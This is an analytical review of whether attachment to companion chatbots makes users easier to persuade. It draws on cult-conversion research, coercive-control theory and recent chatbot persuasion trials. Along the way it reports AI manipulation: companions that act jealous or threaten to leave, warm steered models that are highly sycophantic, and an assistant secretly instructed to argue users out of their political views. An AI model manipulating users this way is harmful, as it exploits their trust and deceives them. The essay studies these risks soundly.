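In the 1970s, many parents and journalists believed that the Unification Church brainwashed its recruits. Some families paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap adult converts and hold them until they gave up the faith. The first theories of brainwashing were about captives subjected to physical force. According to Richardson, in *A Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About New Religious Movements*, later theories replaced force with affection and guilt, and appealed to people with an interest in believing them, such as members' parents.

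The sociologist Eileen Barker tested the idea in research that led to the book *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). Barker interviewed a random sample of British members, usually for eight hours or more, and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. Barker also followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Barker (2011) reports in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that 90% of them did not join, and that most of those who did had left of their own accord within two years. A review of the book in The Spectator (1984) adds that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later.

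The public had a very different impression. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 members, many indignant listeners complained to the station.

Opponents of the church called Barker an apologist. She had attended conferences that the church paid for, and scholars argued over whether to attend them. But her research was independently funded, and an American study found similar numbers. Barker (1986) concluded in *Religious Movements* that mind control could hardly explain membership.

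The figures rule out an irresistible technique, but not a strong one. Very few people would otherwise give up a career to sell flowers for a self-proclaimed messiah, so 4% is a lot, even though people who agree to attend a workshop are already curious.

The figures for staying are also more direct evidence about attachment than the figures for joining. Someone who goes home after a weekend has probably felt rapport at most, so we can learn little about what attachment can do from the 90% who never joined. The 100 or so who joined had more time to become attached, and about 60 of them left anyway, which suggests that affection for a group often fails to hold people, even when the group surrounds them with believers.

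Galanter's American study came closer to isolating the role of the bond. It followed 104 potential converts through a 21-day workshop series, and *Psychological induction into the large-group* reports that 71% dropped out after the first two days. Those who continued felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left. The 9% who eventually joined felt no closer to the group and believed no more of its teaching than the people who dropped out late, but they had weaker personal ties outside it. The comparison is fragile because only about nine people joined, but it suggests that when people feel equally close to a group, their other relationships may determine whether they join.

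Low recruitment is less of a problem for theories about why members stay. Zablocki's *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998) redefined brainwashing as a process that makes leaving harder, including psychologically. Stein's account is similar, since the follower has lost every other refuge. But Newcombe's *Lessons from cults and sectarian groups* describes voluntary departures from extremist groups as frequent and normal. To test Zablocki's idea, researchers would have to find out how many members want to leave but feel unable to, and they can't learn this from counts of joiners and leavers.

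### Coercive control and traumatic bonding

Research on domestic abuse deals more directly with people who want to leave and don't. Evan Stark (not Rodney Stark, Lofland's co-author) argued in *Coercive Control* (2007) that the central harm in many abusive relationships is the loss of liberty. Counting assaults can miss this harm, because some abusers rarely use violence. They cut a partner off from friends, family and money, monitor the partner's movements and calls, and use the threat of punishment to enforce rules about small things such as clothes, meals and housework. Partners learn to obey in advance, and an outsider who sees a single demand may think it trivial.

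England and Wales made coercive control in intimate and family relationships a crime in 2015. Stein quotes a definition of coercive control that begins "a purposeful pattern of behaviour which takes place over time", and argues that the law should also cover cults because a cult takes the place of a follower's family.

The psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter proposed that strong attachments form when one person holds much more power than the other and alternates between mistreatment and affection, a process they called traumatic bonding. Abuse leaves the victim frightened and in need of comfort, which the abuser then provides by apologising or being tender. The relief rewards the victim for staying. Because it comes unpredictably, the victim keeps hoping for it through long periods of abuse.

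Dutton and Painter tested the theory in 1993 with 75 women who had recently left abusive partners. Six months after the separation, women tended to be more attached to their former partners if the treatment had swung between extremes and the partner had held more power. Because the women described the relationships after they had ended, continuing attachment may have affected what they remembered. The study supports the idea that mistreatment mixed with kindness can strengthen a bond. It measured attachment but not obedience, so it doesn't show whether the bond makes a person more likely to accept suggestions. Someone may obey an abusive partner for reasons other than attachment, such as fear, lack of money or the need to protect children.

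Some of these other reasons don't apply to romance fraud, since the criminal usually lives far away and shares no home or children with the victim. *Understanding Romance Fraud* (Cross, Dragiewicz and Richards, 2018) uses the concept of psychological abuse from domestic violence research to analyse interviews with 21 Australian victims. It shows how offenders used non-violent tactics to make victims comply with repeated demands. This kind of control can therefore work at a distance, which makes the comparison with chatbots more plausible. Like Whitty's interviews, though, the study cannot show how often such tactics fail.

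### Comparing these models with a companion chatbot

The table compares ordinary use of a companion app with the most controlling groups and relationships. Many religious movements, including the Buddhist one that Snow and Phillips studied, lack several of these features.

| Feature | Controlling groups and partners | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Constant contact | Members or a partner are around for much of the day | **Present.** The chatbot answers at any hour |
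| Isolation | They break or obstruct outside ties | **Partly present.** Chatting can replace time with people, but the app cannot keep them away |
| Exclusivity | They demand loyalty to one leader, partner or doctrine | **Partly present.** Some companions act jealous, but users can ignore them |
| Monitoring | They check movements, calls and expressions of doubt | **Partly present.** The company can store what users write, but sees little else of their lives |
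| Rules for daily life | They dictate clothes, work, money or marriage | **Absent** in ordinary use |
| Unpredictable reward | They alternate kindness with cruelty | **Partly present.** Replies vary and updates can change a character, but warmth is normal |
| Punishment | They use violence, humiliation or rejection | **Partly present.** A chatbot can express hurt or threaten to leave, and a company can remove features |
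| A group that enforces belief | Other members repeat the doctrine and answer doubts | **Absent.** Most users talk to the chatbot alone |
| A controller with an aim | A leader or partner seeks obedience, money or service | **Present.** A company designs the character and usually wants engagement and revenue |

The most important difference is that Stein's account and traumatic bonding both require a figure who frightens people and then comforts them, while companion apps mostly offer steady comfort. When users are frightened or lonely, the app is usually not the cause. A chatbot may become their only refuge, but they can close it without risking violence. The mechanisms that best explain why people stay in abusive situations therefore apply only weakly to ordinary companion use. They would apply more strongly to a chatbot that alternated between coldness and affection, especially if the user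 had nobody else.

Chatbot users also lack a group of fellow believers, which matters almost as much. Barker describes Unification Church members who had never met Moon but felt he knew them personally. In the movement's early years, they also accepted that he could decide where they lived, what work they did and whom they married. This looks like a parasocial bond that carried enormous authority, but other members helped sustain that authority by telling stories about Moon's life and suffering and by hanging his photograph in every home. A chatbot user does not live among believers who repeat what the chatbot says or notice when the user's faith in it weakens.

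Isolation separates the cases less clearly than the table suggests. Most of Lofland and Stark's converts had no close ties nearby to begin with, so no one had to cut them off. Some users of AI companions may be in the same position. Even users with devoted friends may hear no objections, because the conversations are private and their friends don't know what the chatbot advised. If Galanter's result holds for chatbots, two equally attached users could respond very differently to the same suggestion, depending on who else they talk to.

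Unlike a cult leader, a company that makes its money from subscriptions has no obvious reason to care what its users believe about God or politics. The company is therefore less likely to use their attachment to its AI to change those beliefs, but this doesn't limit how much that attachment could influence them.

Barker's figures are hard to apply to chatbots because the requests differ in size. The church asked people to commit their whole lives, whereas a companion chatbot might suggest a brand of headphones, a way to answer an angry spouse or a candidate in a local election. People who would never join a sect might agree to any of these, and the conversion studies did not measure whether affection makes such small suggestions more persuasive.

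## Experiments on whether rapport makes a chatbot more persuasive

Laboratory experiments can test what the conversion studies could not, because researchers can make the same small request of two groups and vary only how friendly the chatbot is. Most last only a few minutes, so they mainly test the effect of rapport.

### An estate agent and an exercise coach

Research on this question is older than language models. Around 2000, Timothy Bickmore and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began building "relational agents", animated characters designed to form relationships with users. In *Relational Agents*, Bickmore and Cassell (2001) tested one called Rea, which played an estate agent and showed people round virtual homes. One version of Rea discussed only business, while the other also made small talk, particularly before delicate questions such as how much the client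 could afford. Small talk increased trust in Rea, but only among extroverts.

Bickmore and Picard (2005), in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, asked 101 people to use an exercise programme every day for a month. One group had a sociable animated coach called Laura, which chatted, expressed empathy and referred back to earlier conversations. A second group had the same coach without the social behaviour, and a third had no coach. The researchers measured the bond between user and coach with a questionnaire that psychotherapists use to assess how well they and their clients work together. People with the sociable coach reported a stronger bond, liked and trusted the coach more, and were keener to continue after the month ended.

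People whose coach tried to build a bond with them did not exercise detectably more than people whose coach stuck to the task. But with only about 30 people using each version, the trial would usually have missed any effect smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations. It rules out a very large effect of the bond on exercise, but a modest one is still quite possible.

### How researchers create and measure rapport

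Researchers can now try to build rapport without scripting every line of small talk. They can instruct a language model to be warm, give it a name and a life story, or have it chat with participants before it tries to persuade them. Another approach is the Fast Friends procedure, which psychologists designed to produce closeness within minutes. Two strangers answer the same increasingly personal questions and read each other's answers.

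Researchers usually measure closeness with a single question. Participants see pairs of circles representing themselves and their partner, each pair overlapping more than the last, and choose the one that best describes the relationship. The question is quick and sensitive, but someone who picks heavily overlapping circles after 15 minutes may not rely on the partner or miss them the next day.

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, used both methods with 492 university students. The students believed they were exchanging answers with a live partner, but the researchers had collected all the partners' answers beforehand from six real students and six fictional students generated with Google's PaLM 2 model.

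After emotional questions, such as what they valued most in a friendship, participants felt closer to the AI characters (an average of 4.48 on a nine-point scale) than to the real students (3.85), a difference of roughly 0.36 SD. After small talk, the real students scored slightly higher, though the difference could be due to chance. The AI characters' emotional answers contained more words about themselves, their feelings and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who revealed more.

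All of these participants thought their partner was human. The researchers told another group that their partner was an AI, which lowered closeness by about 0.24 SD whether a human or an AI had written the answers. This group also wrote shorter answers, but still felt about one point closer to their partner at the end than at the beginning.

The paper's title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which overstates the evidence. That claim requires evidence that the label changed the AI's advantage over the real students, and the test for this was not significant (p = 0.155). A safer reading is that the AI label made people feel somewhat less close to their partner, but the study was too small to show whether it also removed the AI's advantage.

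The researchers also tried to measure trust through behaviour. In a game with real money, participants could send some to their partner and hope for a return. Almost half sent the maximum, which left so little variation that the researchers dropped the analysis. The study therefore provides good evidence that AI can create closeness quickly, but it doesn't show whether that closeness gives AI influence. Kleinert and colleagues warn that people are more likely to buy things or send money when a friend seems to be asking. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

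### Warmth, personality and a human name

Other experiments did measure decisions. The cleanest is in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), because every version of the AI assistant gave the same arguments. The researchers asked 407 British adults to imagine a city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, at the expense of other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, questioned an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and then decided again.

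The warm assistant added greetings, emojis and praise such as "Great question". Some warm and some neutral assistants also related the arguments to the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The neutral assistant without these personal references was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth reduced the assistant's effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale (0.3 SD), and so did adding only personal references. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as one with neither.

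Participants' decisions hardly differed between the versions. With each version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. There was no control group that reconsidered the budget without an assistant, so some of these people might have changed their minds anyway. But only 9.5% of those who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it, which suggests that the assistant's arguments had an effect.

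The experiment is only weak evidence that warmth makes a chatbot less persuasive. The sample could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or larger, and the effect of warmth was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers. Participants rated even the neutral assistants above the midpoint for warmth, so the experiment compared a fairly friendly assistant with an effusive one, and we can infer little from it about a cold one.

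Yazan and colleagues also distinguished trust in the assistant's competence from emotional trust, which is closer to attachment. Participants with more trust in its competence moved further away from the experts, while those with more emotional trust moved less. Participants rated their trust after the second decision, so the ratings may partly reflect what they had just decided.

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 360 people chatted for three minutes with a chatbot raising money for an invented wildlife charity. The chatbot had one of eight personalities, each either optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational in its arguments. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give. The amounts did not differ significantly between the personalities (p = 0.07).

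Participants who felt closer to the chatbot did give more, about €1 for each step on a seven-step scale. This doesn't show that closeness increases donations, because participants rated their closeness after deciding what to give, and someone who cares about wildlife will probably both give more and warm to a chatbot that raises money for it. The random comparison between optimistic and pessimistic chatbots doesn't support the idea that trust drove donations. People trusted the pessimistic ones less and thought them less competent, but gave them slightly more, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

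Giving a chatbot a name and a life story did not make students more willing to donate in an earlier fundraising experiment either. *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 76 students and compared a nameless chatbot with one called Benji, which claimed to have worked in animal rescue for two years. However, about 82% of the students offered the whole $10 they might win in a raffle, so Benji had almost no room to increase donations.

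Politeness has clearer benefits. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, asked 158 people to imagine making unhealthy or wasteful choices, such as ordering a large pizza or watering plants with a hose. A chatbot then either told them bluntly what they should do or gently suggested an alternative. People found the gentle version dull, but it provoked less reactance and made them more inclined to follow the advice. Neither version tried to build a relationship, so the gentle one's advantage came from not giving orders rather than from rapport.

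Chatbots can also influence people without being liked any better. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment with 53 people in which one chatbot shifted their moral judgements and a control chatbot was not meant to. Participants did not like the first chatbot significantly more than the control, or find it more convincing. The experiment could have been too small to detect a slight difference in liking, but it showed no sign that affection caused the shift.

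### A friendly chat before the persuasion

The best evidence that rapport helps comes from an experiment in which a chatbot other than the friendly one did the persuading. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people in Japan talk with a chatbot that encouraged healthy eating. For three quarters of them, a second chatbot, Yuu, joined as a fellow listener. Yuu expressed doubt at first. In some groups it switched to agreeing halfway through, and in one it kept expressing doubt.

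Some participants first had a short icebreaker chat in which Yuu talked about itself, asked questions and expressed empathy. When Yuu later accepted the advice, these participants changed their attitudes by 0.425 points more on a five-point scale than those who had no icebreaker. They seem to have followed Yuu's example as they would a friend's. When Yuu stayed sceptical after an icebreaker, attitudes changed least.

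Participants who had the icebreaker and saw Yuu change its mind did not shift their attitudes significantly more than the remaining group, who talked only to the persuading chatbot. The reported differences put the advantage at about 0.27 points and imply that adding Yuu without an icebreaker was slightly worse than leaving it out. The icebreaker may therefore have worked partly by repairing the harm done by a doubting companion.

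The icebreaker's topic causes another problem. Yuu chatted with participants about exercise, sleep or cleaning, whichever habit they had rated lowest. Five exchanges about a bad habit could make people more willing to improve their diet even if they felt nothing for Yuu. A chat of the same length about films would have been a better test. The researchers also had no group in which Yuu skipped the icebreaker and stayed sceptical, so they could not tell whether rapport made people follow Yuu in either direction or made them more receptive to healthy living.

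### Information or relationship

Much larger experiments have compared ways of persuading people in a single conversation. In the best-known one, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered each person's own reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect persisted two months later. This fits persuasion by argument better than by charm, whose effects tend to fade.

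The model was also very polite, so friendliness might have made the evidence easier to accept. Rand told Nieman Lab that the team had checked this in a follow-up by instructing the model to stop building rapport and just present the facts, and "it still works just as well". Rand suspected that an openly rude model would do worse. The follow-up result comes from a brief interview remark, but it fits the team's findings in *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation, in which the effect survived most of the changes. The conversations also seem to work whether or not people believe their partner is human. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that they worked even when participants took the AI for a person, a belief that Kleinert and colleagues found increases closeness.

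Political persuasion at first seemed to follow the same pattern. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), instructed models to use one of several strategies, including supplying many facts and much evidence, telling personal stories, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out and listens to the other person's views. Supplying information worked best. Deep canvassing and storytelling are the strategies closest to rapport, although a model can use either without trying to be liked.

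Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, then tested the same information instruction with newer models and 19,145 people. In the earlier study, it had been 2.26 percentage points more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade. This time it made no difference overall. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11.

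To find out why, the researchers had another model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. Seven were associated with larger changes of opinion, including "Rapport & Affirmation", which meant validating the user's concerns or feelings. Using named sources and numbers made almost no difference, and arguing directly against the user was associated with smaller changes.

This is the strongest hint in the large studies that a relationship might matter, but the researchers did not assign the strategies at random. A model can more easily affirm someone who is already being persuaded and is more likely to argue with someone who resists, so the rapport may be a result of successful persuasion. The typical participant also wrote only 68 words in the whole conversation, while the chatbot wrote more than 600, so a relationship had little chance to develop.

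The case that information is what persuades people is even weaker when the aim is to make them act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked 14,779 British adults to support real political causes. In the second of two experiments, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers compared eight strategies, including stirring emotion, making concrete plans, and getting people to agree to small steps before larger ones, as romance scammers do.

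Giving people information about the issue was one of the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. People who said they had learned more from a strategy's conversations changed their attitudes more but were no more likely to sign. The strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, although with so few strategies to compare, even a moderate link could have gone undetected.

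None of the eight strategies was to build a relationship, so the experiment did not test whether rapport would have produced more signatures, and effects that information doesn't explain shouldn't be credited to rapport. But the experiment shows that the studies of attitudes are a poor guide to behaviour, which matters because companion app companies mostly want users to do something, such as keep using the app or pay. Companion apps also already have their users' regular attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting attention may be the hard part of persuading people to act.

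*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that the models were more persuasive than people who were paid to persuade, and attributed this partly to the models' longer, more complex and more confident messages. Emotional content had no significant effect. The models became less persuasive as the experiment went on, possibly because participants got used to their style. If that also happens with companion chatbots, familiarity could make users harder to persuade.

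In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI advisers became more persuasive after they had been helpful, while human advisers did not. This form of rapport depends on usefulness and may be closer to reliance than to affection. A companion chatbot that has given good advice for months could therefore become more persuasive even if the user is not especially fond of it.

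Overall, the large studies show that AI can persuade people without building rapport first. In some experiments, facts explain much of the change in beliefs, but they don't explain why people sign petitions, and telling newer models to use more facts does not always make them more persuasive. The experiments that vary friendliness directly have found little or no gain in influence, which counts against the idea that briefly liking a chatbot makes a large difference. Smaller effects remain possible, since several of these experiments had few participants or used a task that nearly everyone agreed to.

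### Designs and results

The table lists the main experiments according to what the researchers varied.

| Experiment | People | What differed between groups | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bickmore and Picard | 101 | Sociable coach, task-only coach or no coach, for a month | Bond and exercise | Stronger bond with the sociable coach, no detectable gain in exercise over the task-only coach |
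| Kleinert and colleagues | 492 | AI or human answers, small talk or emotional questions, AI or human label | Closeness | AI ahead after emotional questions; the AI label lowered closeness |
| Yazan and colleagues | 407 | Warmth and personal references, with the same arguments | Confidence in experts and a budget decision | Each reduced persuasion alone; no detectable effect on decisions |
| Genç and colleagues | 360 | Eight chatbot personalities | Donation from a virtual €10 | No significant difference |
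| Novozhilova and colleagues | 76 | Name and life story or neither, emotional or logical appeal | Willingness to donate | No gain from the name and story, but most people offered everything |
| Cox and colleagues | 158 | Direct, polite or hesitant advice | Reactance and intentions | Politeness lowered reactance and raised intentions |
| Sasaki and Inaba | 480 | Icebreaker with a fellow listener, and whether it accepted the advice | Attitude to healthy eating | The icebreaker helped when the listener agreed, but not significantly beyond a lone persuader |
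| Chen and colleagues | 19,145 | Seven models, plain or information instruction | Policy opinions | No overall gain from information; rapport went with larger changes |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 14,779 | Conversation or control, and eight strategies | Attitudes, petitions and donations | Information changed attitudes but was the weakest strategy for petitions |

### From ten minutes of rapport to months of attachment

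A long relationship with a chatbot can involve guilt, fear of loss and the gradual replacement of other advisers, none of which had time to develop in these experiments' short chats. The weak results for warmth are therefore some evidence about the effect of liking a chatbot, but almost none about its influence on a user who would grieve for it.

The participants also differ, because people choose to install a companion app, often because they want company, while experiments assign a chatbot to whoever signs up. Suppose only one participant in 20 is inclined to form a strong bond, and the bond raises persuasion by 0.4 SD in that person and not at all in the others. The average effect would be 0.02 SD, which none of the experiments on warmth or personality could detect. The average effect would be much larger in an app whose users were mostly people inclined to form such a bond.

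In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), 52 students in Singapore spent five days chatting to ChatGPT as a friend and five days writing a journal. They attributed more empathy to AI after the chats than after the journal. The researchers did not then have ChatGPT try to persuade the students of anything, so the study does not show whether the chats made it more influential.

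None of the language model experiments described above randomly varies the bond, checks that attachment has formed, and then measures persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) gave all its users four weeks to get used to the chatbot first, so it did not vary the bond.

Bickmore and Picard's exercise coach study, now more than 20 years old, comes closest to testing whether emotional attachment makes users easier to influence. The researchers randomly varied the coach's social behaviour for a month, found that users formed a stronger bond with the more social version, and compared how much of the coach's advice each group followed. But the groups were small, and a good working relationship with a coach is much weaker than the attachment some people feel to an AI companion.

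A modern version would be difficult to run. People given the distant chatbot may stop using it, and those who remain would no longer be comparable with the group given the affectionate one. Researchers could pay everyone to continue, but paid daily conversations might not create the same bond as ones people seek out. Researchers would also have to justify building real attachment in people and then trying to exploit it. A harmless suggestion, such as which of two equally good charities should receive a donation, would make this easier to justify, but it could not show what attached users would do when the stakes are high.

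## Trials lasting weeks: growing attachment, advice-taking and political views

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran something close to a modern version of the exercise coach study, with a language model in place of the animated coach. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they recruited 2,028 British adults, randomly assigned them warmer or colder chatbots, and paid them to talk to these every weekday for four weeks. Of those who started the conversations, 91% were still taking part at the end, and people with colder chatbots were no more likely to leave. The trial is the best evidence so far that a model's behaviour can make people attached to it. The researchers also measured whether people with warmer chatbots were easier to influence, but the paper does not include those results.

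### A dial for warmth

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer before producing the next word. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to those numbers partway through to push the model towards a particular behaviour.

Kirk and colleagues built about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a formal, impersonal reply to the same message. They then used these examples to train a list of numbers that made the relationship-seeking reply more likely when added to the model (Meta's Llama 3.1 70B) and the impersonal reply more likely when subtracted from it.

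Researchers can also add just a fraction of the vector. The trial used five settings, from -1 (subtract the whole vector) through 0 (leave the model unchanged) to +1 (add the whole vector). Telling the model to be warm or cold would have been easier, but users can persuade a model to drop such instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

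### Four weeks of daily conversations

Each conversation lasted five to ten minutes. Half the participants discussed personal matters such as health, work and relationships, and the other half discussed British policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Half the chatbots remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had only one session and answered more questions about a month later.

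The table shows how much higher participants' ratings were with the two warm settings than with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.48 |
| Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.34 |
| How engaging the AI was | +7.40 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (separation distress) | +6.04 |
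| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 |
| How likeable the AI was | +5.44 |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious | +4.93 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| How helpful the AI was | +0.22 (not significant) |

Because the researchers assigned the settings at random, the warm behaviour must have caused these differences, but most of them are modest. The average ratings for separation distress, reliance and feeling understood all lay between 42 and 50, so the typical participant was slightly closer to denying any sadness than to admitting it. Some Replika users' grief was much stronger. The comparison is also with a deliberately cold chatbot, so the figures probably overstate the effect of making an ordinary assistant somewhat warmer.

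Attachment, engagement and the wish for future companionship all peaked when warmth was set to +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because people found so much emotion from a machine off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model scored about +0.28 and the trend was upwards, so companies may already be near the peak without having aimed for it.

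Participants' enjoyment and attachment moved in different directions over the month. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Feelings of being understood also declined. But sadness at the end of the week grew by about 2 points a week across all the settings, and faster with the warm ones. Psychologists who study addiction describe this as wanting something more while liking it less. About 23% of participants individually showed this pattern, although the classification counted even the slightest rise or fall. About one more person showed it for every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one.

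Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot altogether. They were also about to lose a paid daily routine, which could explain some of the increase but not the gap between the warm and cold versions, because everyone received the same pay.

The researchers also looked for attachment in participants' behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took extra time for no extra pay. Forty-four percent accepted, and their separation distress averaged 66 points, against 36 among those who declined. But people with warm versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, partly because many users of the coldest version also did. This measure supports the idea that people had become attached, but is only weak evidence that warmth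 was the cause.

A single session had much less effect. Among the 1,506 people who had only one session, those who used a warm version of the AI were no more interested in AI companionship a month later than those who used a cold version.

### The missing results on persuasion

None of the outcomes in the table measures persuasion. People can regard a chatbot as a friend and miss it without adopting its opinion of a housing policy. The changed beliefs about AI consciousness don't show persuasion either, because users may have drawn their own conclusions from a chatbot that talked about its feelings.

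Reliance comes closest to measuring influence. It combined two statements, one about wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and one about having used its information or acted on its advice that week. Acting on advice is a form of influence, but the paper doesn't report it separately. The effect of warmth on reliance was only just significant (p = 0.042), and the topic of conversation mattered about three times as much. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.61 points higher on reliance than people who discussed policy, perhaps because a conversation about sleep or a difficult manager gives a person something to act on.

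The trial did test influence directly. Each week, the chatbot talked with participants about a moral dilemma, giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, and whether they would continue with the study. Participants who discussed policies also rated their support for each policy before and after the conversation. Kirk and colleagues left the analysis of the influence tasks for a separate paper, which does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

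Those results could nearly settle whether a bond makes people more susceptible. The timing of any effect would be especially informative. If people follow a warm chatbot because they enjoy its company, its advantage should be greatest in the first week and then shrink, as the engagement ratings did. If they follow it because they are attached, the advantage should start small and grow.

Sycophancy will complicate the interpretation. In tests at settings 1.5 times as strong as the trial's extremes, the cold model scored 37% for sycophancy and the warm model 89%. A warm version may therefore give up a debate that a cold version would continue, and so appear less persuasive for reasons unrelated to attachment. With someone who already partly agrees, the same tendency could make it appear more persuasive.

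The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in the trial, treats persuasion and relationship-seeking as separate capabilities. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the institute's research, Gausen suggests that a system could use the rapport it has built with a user to persuade them more effectively. She reports large studies of each capability but no test of the two together.

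### How readily people take a chatbot's advice

People often follow a chatbot's advice without having formed a bond with it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), another study from the institute, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues asked 2,302 people in Britain to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. More than 60% said they had followed the advice even when the stakes were high.

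These figures rely on participants' reports of their own behaviour, and some participants may have done what they already intended to do. Someone told by a chatbot to exercise more could go for one walk and truthfully say they followed its advice. The researchers didn't compare the chatbot's advice with the same advice from a friend or a leaflet, so the study can't show how much of the compliance was due to the AI.

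The high rate also limits how much attachment could add. If about three-quarters of people follow everyday advice from a chatbot they have just met, the figure would rise by only 24 points even if attached users followed all of it. The effect of attachment would be easier to see with advice that people usually ignore from a stranger, such as to spend a lot of money or stop seeing a friend.

Luettgau and colleagues varied whether the chatbot had access to participants' personal details and answers to earlier questions. With access, 77.7% of participants said they followed its advice, compared with 73.6% without it. The chatbot gave about as many suggestions either way, so this information may have made them more suitable. The result fits the idea that a chatbot gains influence from what users disclose to it, although the difference was small. In an exploratory analysis, people also followed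 advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them. However, the researchers did not randomize the flattery, and their overall measure of sycophancy showed no clear link with following advice.

A longer trial at Google DeepMind tracked both advice-taking and closeness. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot remembered previous conversations, another had a profile of the user from a long questionnaire, and a third had only the current conversation.

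People felt closer to all three versions over time, by about 0.19 SD per session, and became more willing to take the chatbot's advice, by about 0.08 SD per session. Closeness may have made people more receptive, but their ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness rose over the same days, and growing respect for its competence would explain the increase just as well. The topics also changed daily, and some may have suited practical advice better than others. Akbulut and colleagues make no causal claim about closeness and advice-taking.

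Personalisation did not make people feel closer to the chatbot, and it made them less willing to take its advice after the first session, by 0.35 to 0.41 SD. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much too soon may provoke reactance. That can't be the whole explanation, because participants were also less willing to take advice from the version with memory, which had nothing to remember in the first session. The cause may instead be the instructions on how to personalise replies, which the version without personal information did not have.

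On the last day, the researchers tested whether people would accept bad suggestions. Participants had to list plausible new uses for a household object, with a bonus that supposedly depended on their answers. Some of the ideas the AI offered were physically impossible. People who had spent the week with a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible ideas than others. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, but this was an exploratory result. Since closeness was about equal across the versions, the test shows little about whether closeness makes people less critical.

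### Eight weeks of unannounced arguments

Political opinions are a harder test, because people don't usually ask a chatbot to change them. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built an assistant with web search, voice and other features of commercial products. They invited almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and randomised 3,160 of them.

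Participants used the assistant for four weeks on paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with a secret instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. It was to do this whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation, in a sentence or two and at most once per conversation. The other participants used the same assistant without the instruction. At the end, 632 of them also had one conversation with a separate chatbot that openly argued against their view.

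Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (SD) in the intended direction, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the stealth campaign would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

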